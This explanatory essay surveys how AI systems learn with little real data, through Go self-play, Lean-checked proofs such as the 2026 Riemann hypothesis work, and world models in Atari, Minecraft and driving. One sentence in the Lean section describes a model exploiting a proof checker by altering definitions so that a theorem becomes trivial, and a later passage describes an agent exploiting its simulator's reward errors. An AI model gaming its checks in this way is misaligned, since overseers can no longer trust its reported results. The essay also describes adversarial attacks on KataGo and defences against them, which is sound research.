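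Programmers have increasingly reset practice games to saved positions. AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position, which *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) identifies as a major inefficiency in long games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that starts half its games from saved positions, more often choosing those where the search substantially corrected the network's estimate, so that it practises what it had misjudged.

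Cheap games matter most of all. At one game a day, AlphaZero's chess training would have taken 120,000 years.

### The attacks on KataGo

Even 21 million games cover very little of Go. At around 200 moves each, they contain about 4 billion positions, out of roughly 10¹⁷² possible ones. A program has to generalise to the rest, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo sometimes fails badly at this.

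Researchers trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to its weights. The first successful attack worked when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule, they trained a second attacker, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

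This attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97 percent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

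The ring attack exposes a real gap in what KataGo has learned about Go, even though any player could be beaten by an opponent who had practised endlessly against a frozen copy of them. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. People can also learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation.

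KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo versions and two other defences by training attackers against each. One of the other defences was nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer.

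| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker from the same process | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent came from a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. All the other attacks were variants of the ring attack. None of the defences removed the weakness, but they made attacks need more computation, and the new attacker in the third row won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 simulations.

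Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, although they did not test this directly. A program whose only opponent shares its blind spots is unlikely to enter the positions that would expose them. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example from chess, in which standard search avoided a position that the network misjudged, so training never corrected the error. According to KataGo's documentation, reproduced in Le Bottin Linux's *KataGo*, outside data helps with situations that arise in human games but not in self-play.

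Missing positions cannot be the whole explanation. In the nine-round defence, 18 percent of the defender's games were against an attacker, and it learned to beat each attacker it met. It then lost to rings of a slightly different size or shape, which a person would see as the same trick. So the superhuman program still has weak sample efficiency, which shows wherever it has had little practice. Go developers can generate more examples overnight, but a medical program with the same weakness would need data from more patients.

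### Where the programs stand now

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar are no longer in use, but DeepMind has since applied the same combination of a network, search and an exact checker to mathematical proofs in a system called AlphaProof. Professional Go players still study with KataGo and similar programs for hours a day.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, starting each with a two-stone advantage. He had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four consumer graphics cards (*Yangcheng Evening News* [羊城晚报], *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). Shin lost the first game and won the other two, becoming the first person to win a series against an advanced AI engine, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Under these conditions, KataGo's advantage over the best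 human appears to be about two stones. Shin has narrowed the gap by training with AI for more than ten hours a day, so part of his skill comes from the programs' millions of games.

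## Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have traditionally judged a proof by reading it, which can take specialists months. If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check it instead, often in seconds. An AI system can then practise mathematics much as AlphaZero practised Go, where the rules determine the winner. In 2026, AI models proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades.

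### What Lean does

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its creator, de Moura (2025), compares proving a theorem in Lean to a game. The board shows the known facts and the remaining goal, and each move, called a tactic, changes the goal. For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a player starts with a = 2k + 1 and b = 2m + 1 and needs a whole number r for which a + b = 2r. Proposing r = k + m + 1 leaves the goal 2k + 1 + 2m + 1 = 2(k + m + 1), which a tactic for routine algebra proves. If the player had proposed r = k + m, no tactic could have finished the proof. Once a proof is finished, a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic.

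Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and nobody needs to understand the argument. But it doesn't check that the definitions are right. If someone defines "odd" wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong numbers. Most users therefore build on Mathlib, a shared library whose definitions specialists have examined.

For years, formal mathematics was short of data. Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, attribute this to the large amount of work needed to translate human proofs into a form that a machine can check. The shortage was worst in geometry, so their program, AlphaGeometry, learned from theorems that it generated itself. For most other subjects, Mathlib was the obvious source. Google DeepMind extracted about 300,000 examples from it, a hundredth of the number of human moves that AlphaGo had started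 with. Each example paired a position in a proof with the tactic that a person chose there.

AI has since taken over much of the translation. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in September that mathematicians no longer needed to write Lean code themselves, and that Anthropic had just formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind used the Mathlib examples to train AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe in the journal Nature. It has a network of 3 billion parameters, small by current standards. After pretraining on 300 billion tokens and learning from the human examples, it improved by practising:

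1. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, as Hubert and colleagues report. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation can still be a good exercise, because Lean can check a proof of whatever the statement happens to say.
2. For each statement, the network proposed tactics and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's explored where they led. When a tactic split the goal into several cases, the program had to prove all of them. Half the time it tried to disprove the statement, so false statements were useful too.
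3. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on the steps that had led to valid proofs. The program kept up to 60 million examples from its own searches, 200 times as many as people had supplied.
4. For a hard target problem, the system generated variants of it, such as special cases, and repeated the training on these.

The program also adjusted how much effort it spent on each statement. It allowed 250 search simulations for a new statement and raised the limit by 17 percent after each failure, up to 16,000. It spent little time on statements it could already prove reliably, which got a thousandth of the weight of the most useful ones.

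Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which equalled a silver medal. Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on past Olympiad problems with different amounts of computing, measured in the time one of Google's AI chips would need. The two larger amounts include training on variants.

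| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 chip-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 chip-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 chip-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The largest computing budget, 360,000 times the smallest, nearly doubled AlphaProof's success rate in number theory, but AlphaProof still failed on four out of five combinatorics problems. Lean is equally reliable in all three subjects, so a perfect checker and a great deal of computing are not always enough to find a proof.

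### How selection adds information

A model can learn something new from its own output if its proofs can be checked. Suppose it proves a certain theorem in 1 percent of its attempts. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts include at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996 percent. The model may not be able to identify the correct proofs, but the proof checker Lean can, so the model can be trained on them.

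If a share p of attempted proofs is correct, a checker that keeps only those adds log₂(1/p) bits of information. This is about 6.6 bits at a success rate of 1 percent and 20 bits at one in a million. One success takes 1/p attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the number of attempts needed.

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 1,000 attempts will include a correct proof to select only about 0.1 percent of the time. Selection therefore works only if the model's success rate is not much lower than one divided by the number of attempts it can make.

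Practising on easier problems can make a hard theorem easier for a model to prove. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, but a series of variants leads up to it, and mastering each variant makes success on the next a hundred times more likely. The model then has three steps, each with about a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, so it needs roughly 300 attempts instead of a million. This is why practising on variants can help AlphaProof with problems that a longer search would not solve. It depends on finding suitable variants, and on lessons from one carrying over to the next.

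Computation can add to the data if we measure information by what a learner with limited computing power can extract. The standard measure in information theory leads to a different conclusion. Under that measure, a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that no amount of computation can increase the information that a set of data contains about the world. A proof then adds nothing, since it follows from the axioms. But that measure leaves out the work of computing. A 600-digit number fully determines its prime factors, yet being told them may save someone centuries of computing.

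This is enough for mathematics because every proof follows from axioms the model already has. But the results of an experiment that nobody has run cannot be derived from anything in a computer. DeBardeleben (2026) writes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that an "unmade measurement is unavailable to a model".

### Training without a checker

Models that train on their own output without a checker tend to get worse over several generations. Researchers call this *model collapse*, and it is partly due to chance. Suppose 1 percent of proofs use an unusual technique. If a model learns this share exactly and then writes 100 proofs, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will use the technique. A successor trained only on those proofs will then have no examples of it to learn from. If the technique survives, its share rises or falls at random in each generation until it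 either disappears or displaces everything else. With a starting share of 1 percent, it has a 99 percent chance of eventually disappearing.

Errors make the problem worse because each generation of models learns its predecessor's mistakes as facts. A single round of training can still be useful, as it was with the synthetic documents described earlier, despite their errors. Larger samples slow the loss of rare material, and keeping original data in the training set can prevent it.

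A model that trains only on its own successful proofs may come to rely on the few methods that succeed most often. A proof checker removes errors but does not bring back the rarer techniques. Throughout AlphaProof's main training, a tenth of the examples came from Mathlib, a library of human-written proofs.

A human expert can also do the checking, but selection is then limited by how fast the expert can read. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT in late 2025 to work on a question from 1983 about an optimisation method. ChatGPT's proofs were repeatedly wrong, but they often contained correct steps, which Ryu kept and fed back to it. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours over three days, and the full result a few days later.

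### How AI models reached the results of 2026

AlphaProof works only on statements in Lean. The open conjectures of 2026 were settled by general language models, which can read papers, write programs and reason in ordinary language. Such a model can use Lean while it works, and DeBardeleben notes that some of OpenAI's agents did. It can also use Lean only at the end, to check a proof it has already found. Formal self-play like AlphaProof's therefore does not explain these results on its own.

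An example from August concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for this distribution lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven minimum to 67.2 percent.

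An employee who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 looked for new ideas but found none. Another 13 checked the arguments, and another two helped write the paper. The employee mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going".

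The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, or about 23 million words, which is more than a tenth of what a person hears and reads by age 18. During this search, Claude checked its work with thousands of numerical tests against known zeros and with criticism from copies of itself. These checks are weaker than Lean, because copies of a model may share its blind spots, as the Go programs did. Claude and another employee translated the proof into Lean separately. The proof combined a recent series of papers with one from 2000, so most of what Claude needed was already in the literature.

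On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger set of results. DeBardeleben reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results, or about one family for every eleven problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and those without one may contain errors.

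These numbers fit the selection argument. The model was close enough to a solution on several hundred problems to find an answer in one session, where it could try many ideas, but apparently not on most of the others. People learn about such a success rate only when a company reports how many problems it tried. The mathematician Terence Tao had earlier told Quanta Magazine that AI's successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures".

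The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no person had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help, according to her first impressions on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. The paper centred on a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the codes researchers had used before.

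People had been making progress too. Three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

Another October result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is a weaker form of Riemann's conjecture. It places the zeros within a certain distance of the line, rather than on it, and that distance is smaller than mathematicians could previously prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts worked through the proof within two weeks. They had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it connected well-known ones in a way nobody had noticed.

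### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had guided Claude far more closely than OpenAI had guided its model in October. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his announcement, in which he describes setting out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, then leading Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The timeline runs from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks.

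Alpöge chose where Claude should look, which raised the chance that an attempt would make progress in a way that selection alone could not. Such guidance can save computing that would otherwise go to more attempts. The proof shows what Claude could do with an expert who had planned since his student days to work on this problem, but it is weaker evidence of what Claude could have done alone.

He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it in a statement that two organisations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

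- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists had already examined it as part of Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
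- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The third check matters especially for proofs by AI, because a model rewarded for satisfying a checker may learn to exploit it, for instance by changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. The comparison rules this out because people wrote the target statement beforehand.

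Lean checks only the Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another famous result, OpenAI's September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. They found that its Lean proof does not match the written one. The theorem is proved, but readers cannot assume that the written proof is right.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and that OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. The question had been open since the late 1970s. The two proofs came within hours of each other, which suggests that the companies' models became able to solve it at about the same time.

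### What this means for the argument for a ceiling

AI models have solved open conjectures, for which there were no existing solutions to learn from, so a shortage of direct examples does not by itself prevent success. The models succeeded because they could transfer knowledge from the literature on neighbouring problems and check large numbers of attempts with little effort. Both are substitutes for direct examples that should be missing under premise 3, so the premise is false for mathematics.

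Premise 1 still holds in mathematics. AlphaProof used 80 million statements to reach the level of a very good school student, who has seen a tiny fraction of that number. Claude went through 650 failed ideas and used dozens of copies of itself to make progress on the zeta function, though in mathematics this many failures do little harm.

It is harder to say whether the models think better than mathematicians or only read more and try more often. Specialists had access to the same papers, and they had 167 years to work on Riemann's problem. Claude's August bound and the quasi-Riemann proof both combined known ideas, which a system that has read nearly everything is well placed to do. The new code in the Unique Games proof is better evidence of originality. It also counts against the abstraction barrier, the suspicion that a model trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts.

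Almost nobody knew how close the models were to succeeding. Williams notes that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Shortly before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035, according to Mowshowitz, and Claude itself gave a 0.05 percent chance that such an attempt would succeed within 40 days. Until someone makes enough attempts, a success rate of one in a hundred looks the same as one in a million. So past failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, at least where few people have tried with the latest models.

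Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, said that the methods that have worked in mathematics should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That condition is hard to meet, since few sciences have a test as quick and certain as Lean. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

### Unread proofs and the choice of questions

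Many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and a long Lean proof does little to explain that. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage welcomed the result but argued that having a proof is now separate from understanding it. Alpöge himself has said that his code is full of rubbish, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026).

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the short version proves the same theorems. He has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI models. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not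 prove. AI can therefore also help people understand a proof, but they cannot leave that work to a proof checker.

Choosing what to prove is another skill. Riemann posed his hypothesis and the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, while OpenAI's model started from about 4,000 problems it was given. DeBardeleben expects the choice of questions to limit science once answers are easy to get, though he concedes that capable AI should make choosing easier too.

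One case suggests that finding mathematical objects and recognising that they are interesting can be separate skills. Quanta Magazine reports that in October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection, to search for large values of a quantity connected with ways of shuffling cards. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that did well. When the mathematicians studied the program, they realised that the structures it produced contained enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which nobody had looked for in 50 years of work on the subject, and recognised that these were interesting.

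Lean cannot help a model learn this kind of recognition, because it accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is deep or pointless. Mathematicians often find out whether a new definition or conjecture was worth making only after others have used it for years. These judgments are few and slow to arrive, so in this respect mathematics is a field where data are scarce.

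## Atari, Minecraft and driving: practice inside a learned simulator

The rules of Go determine exactly what each move does, so a program can practise entirely in simulation. Most activities have no such rules, and when nobody can write a simulator, an AI system has to learn one from records of what happened after each action. Researchers call a learned simulator a *world model*. If a system can build one from a little real experience and then practise inside it, that practice can substitute for much of the missing data in premise 3.

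*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an estimate of p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′ and reward r. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point produces an imagined sequence of any length. Training usually goes round a loop:

1. The agent, the part of the system that chooses actions, acts in the real environment for a short time while the program records what happens.
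2. Training adjusts the world model until it predicts these records well.
3. The agent practises inside the world model by reinforcement learning, with predicted rewards in place of real ones.
4. The improved agent returns to the real environment and reaches new situations. The model often predicts these badly, and the new records correct it.

SimPLe, a 2019 program for Atari video games, recorded 6,400 real frames in each round and then practised on 16,000 imagined sequences, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

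### Two hours of Atari

SimPLe's experiments became a standard test called Atari 100k. The agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. A step lasts four frames, so this is about two hours of play per game.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the strongest programs on this test. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, and a second predicts how an action will change that list and what reward will follow. A third suggests actions, and a fourth estimates future reward. The program then searches ahead much as AlphaZero does, but uses its own predictions instead of the game's real rules. It doesn't have to generate the next screen, so it can ignore details that don't affect play.

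EfficientZero V2 also learns more from old records. Rewards recorded in the first few minutes reflect a beginner's play, and a better player might have earned far more from the same position. The program therefore searches again from the old position with its latest networks and learns from the new estimate of future rewards. It uses the actual rewards instead early in training, when its model is still poor, and for its most recent records.

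Scores on Atari 100k run from 0 for random play to 1 for a person. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) explains that the person gets to know each game under the same limit on practice, so the comparison is with a novice. EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, but the raw scores vary enormously:

| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
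| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

The program beat the person on 15 of the 26 games. Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for about half of the mean.

Its best games mostly give frequent rewards for quick reactions. In Breakout, every brick the ball hits earns points. In Private Eye, a detective has to find clues around a city and take them to the right places, so the player can go a long time without earning anything. A person at least starts with some idea of what a detective does. But if the agent's early records contain almost no rewards, the world model learns to predict almost none, and practising inside it teaches the agent nothing useful.

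In Freeway, the player scores a point only when a chicken reaches the far side of a busy road. The first EfficientZero scored 21.8 on this game, so the newer version's zero probably means that it never got across during its two hours of play, rather than that traffic is hard to predict. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man are mazes that call for systematic exploration. On nine of the games, the human player outscored all nine programs that Wang and colleagues compared. Other programs, trained with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, have beaten the human baseline across a larger set of 57 Atari games, but with far more real play.

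Recent work has not removed the weakness. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reported a best score of 1,205 on Alien, still about a sixth of the person's. A program in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) beat the person on 14 games, with a median of 1.05. It has no world model and instead trains repeatedly on its stored records. Careful reuse of real data can therefore achieve much of what imagined play does, at least in Atari.

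*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) found that strong agents can contain world models that predict poorly when tested on their own, so a high score doesn't prove that the world model is good.

### Whether imagined games count as practice

EfficientZero plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one, as Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Whether it learns more efficiently than a person depends on whether simulated games count as experience. Byrnes, who made a similar point about AlphaZero, objects that imagined games are still practice. A person who plays chess in their head is paying little attention to anything else, so mental rehearsal takes the place of other experience. Counting only real games would be fairer if the brain also ran unconscious simulations much faster than real time, but Byrnes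 finds that implausible.

He is right if the question is how machine learning compares with human learning. EfficientZero V2 had only two hours of real play but much more practice overall, so its scores are weak evidence that it learns the way a person does.

The objection is much weaker where real data are scarce and computing is plentiful, and Byrnes accepts that these techniques are useful there. A chemist who can run only 200 experiments cares about how many real observations a method needs, and doesn't mind if it also needs a million simulated ones. By that count, EfficientZero V2 did at least as well as a novice on 15 games, so premise 1, that AI systems need many examples for each skill, is false for those games.

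Patel suggests that language models could one day do something similar by building a simulation of a user's work and practising in it before the next session. He calls the idea speculative because the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is a larger test. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated landscape, where players gather wood and stone, make tools and dig for rarer materials. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

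*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human play. All of its trained agents found one within 100 million steps in the real game, which is nearly 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players, including their keystrokes and mouse movements, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The world model first learned to predict the video from the actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised inside the world model, where a separate part of the network predicted the rewards.

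The researchers then ran 1,000 one-hour tests in the real game. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine diamonds, in 29 percent. It found a diamond in 0.7 percent, or about seven tests. An agent that learned only by imitation, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent.

Anyone who knows the game would find far more than seven diamonds in a thousand hours. Dreamer 4 also learned from more hours of play than DreamerV3. Its advantage is that the data already existed. That would matter in a field where a half-trained agent could break equipment or hurt someone, if the field has an archive of competent work to learn from.

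Such an archive may need to include people's actions for only a small part of the video. When Hafner and colleagues kept the keystrokes and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model still got 85 percent of the benefit of having them all by one measure of accuracy, and 100 percent by another. It learned most of how the game works from video alone. They also trained the world model on recordings of robots, and people could then direct a simulated robot to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. Hafner now runs Embo, which is developing AI for general-purpose robots.

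In November 2026, *Embodied Graph* reported a world model that tracks the relations between objects. It beat DreamerV3 in Minecraft, with the largest gains on tasks that take many steps.

### How errors grow, and how agents exploit them

Long tasks are hard for world models because each prediction starts from the one before. Let e_t be the distance between the imagined and the real situation after t steps, ε the largest error the model makes in a single step, and L the factor by which a small difference can grow from one step to the next. Then

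e_{t+1} ≤ L · e_t + ε

and, if the sequence starts from a real situation,

e_t ≤ ε · (L^t − 1)/(L − 1)

With L = 1.02, the error can reach 17ε after 15 steps and about 2,600ε after 200. DreamerV3 therefore simulates only 15 steps at a time and uses an estimate of future reward in place of later steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that even 15 may be too many.

The effect is easy to see when people play inside a world model. In Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft, a player placed a few blocks and large structures appeared that nobody had built. Players completed 5 of 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so the landscape may change if a player looks away for longer.

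Practice makes these errors worse because the agent looks for whatever earns the highest predicted reward. Suppose 1,000 strategies are equally good, and the model misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The one that looks best will seem about 3.2 points better than it is. An agent trained on the model's predictions will choose that strategy, then look for others like it.

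Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, followed this process in a game where two teams of five heroes fight each other. The agent trained only on imagined sequences of 1,400 steps in a learned simulator, then played real games against the game's built-in computer opponent. At first it won none. With longer imagined games and better-chosen rewards, it won 33.7 percent of its games when playing one of the two sides.

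Further training then repeatedly cut the agent's wins in real games from about 30 in 60 to between zero and eight, and none of Kieto's measurements inside the simulator revealed the decline. The simulator gave too much reward for gaining experience safely and penalised deaths, so the agent was learning to avoid fights. In real games it seldom lost a hero, but it ran out of time without winning.

Kieto stopped this by repeatedly retraining the world model on the agent's latest real games and penalising the agent for straying far from the version of itself that had done best in reality. Retraining mattered because the model was least accurate in the situations that the agent had learned to seek out. In the agent's own games, the old model predicted 1.79 times the actual number of destroyed towers, while the retrained model predicted 1.16 times the actual number. *Reading, Writing, Sharing,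 and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robot training system that feeds new attempts back to the world model for the same reason.

The final agent won 70.2 percent of 600 games on that side. It was still weaker than its opponent, which wins every game from that side when it plays itself. Neither program won any games from the other side.

The agent's playing style also matched the errors in its simulator. Stuns, which briefly disable an enemy, hardly ever occurred in the imagined games, and the agent seldom used them. Heroes died less than half as often in the imagined games as in real ones, and the agent took so many risks that it lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. An AI trained to treat simulated patients who never had side effects would presumably become reckless in the same way.

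Kieto used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the agent. The whole project cost only a few hundred dollars in computing, but no laboratory could run 46,000 experiments to check whether its simulator was misleading. The loss of performance between simulator and reality is the *simulation gap*, which researchers usually call the sim-to-real gap. In this game, Kieto could measure it only by playing real games.

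Dreamer 4 could not correct its errors by playing the real game, so its designers penalised the agent for moving too far from the recorded players' behaviour and trained the world model to cope with slightly corrupted images of the past. They also trained the world model on ordinary play as well as successes, since a model trained only on successes might predict success whatever the agent did.

### Driving

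Transformer estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Earlier in 2026, Alphabet's Waymo had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, or about 330,000 times as many. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software, but they have to supervise it.

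These figures overstate how much practice the software needed. Many of Waymo's miles are taxi trips by cars that could already drive, and the teenager has had many years to learn how people and objects move. But Waymo has also trained its software on billions of miles simulated by a world model. Waymo developed the model from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and it generates matching camera and laser data. Tesla also trains in its own world model. So a lack of simulated practice can't explain why the two companies have needed so much data.

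The resulting Waymo robotaxi service operated in 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and expanded further in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day, but nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An AI that needs vast amounts of data can evidently master a messy physical task, but the number of rides doesn't show whether it drives better than a careful person.

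Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose argument Transformer summarises, point out that self-driving cars improve through repeated practice, much as AlphaZero did, but have taken decades where AlphaZero took hours. They attribute this to safety and other practical limits on how fast each round of learning can go. AlphaZero could lose a million games without harming anyone, but a car company has to test each new version cautiously before it can learn from that version's mistakes on the road. If each round takes six months, twenty rounds take ten years, however fast the computers are.

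Checking is even slower when accidents are rare. Suppose people have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. If a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter and is exactly as safe as people, it would have about ten fatal crashes in five years. A fleet twice as safe would have about five. Even after five years, the less safe fleet would have a 7 percent chance of having had five or fewer. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and near misses, but only if these are a good guide to fatal crashes.

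Progress may also be slow because the computer in the car is too small. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or about one for every 4,700 synapses in the human brain. The world model can be as large as a data centre allows, but the network that steers has to fit on the car's computer. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for text, more data can make up for a small network only up to a point.

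That could partly explain why so much data is needed, though people don't use their whole brain to drive, and the constants for text may not apply to driving. A larger onboard computer might let each version learn more from the same miles, but it would not shorten the road tests between versions.

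## Fusion control and new materials: simulators built from known physics

Waymo had to learn its traffic simulator from recordings because nobody can write equations for how other drivers behave. Physicists have equations for magnetic fields and electrons, and a simulator built on those equations can generate data about situations nobody has recorded. This should help most where real experiments are expensive. Researchers have tried it with fusion reactors and new materials, and the difference in results bears on premise 3.

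### A controller for a fusion reactor

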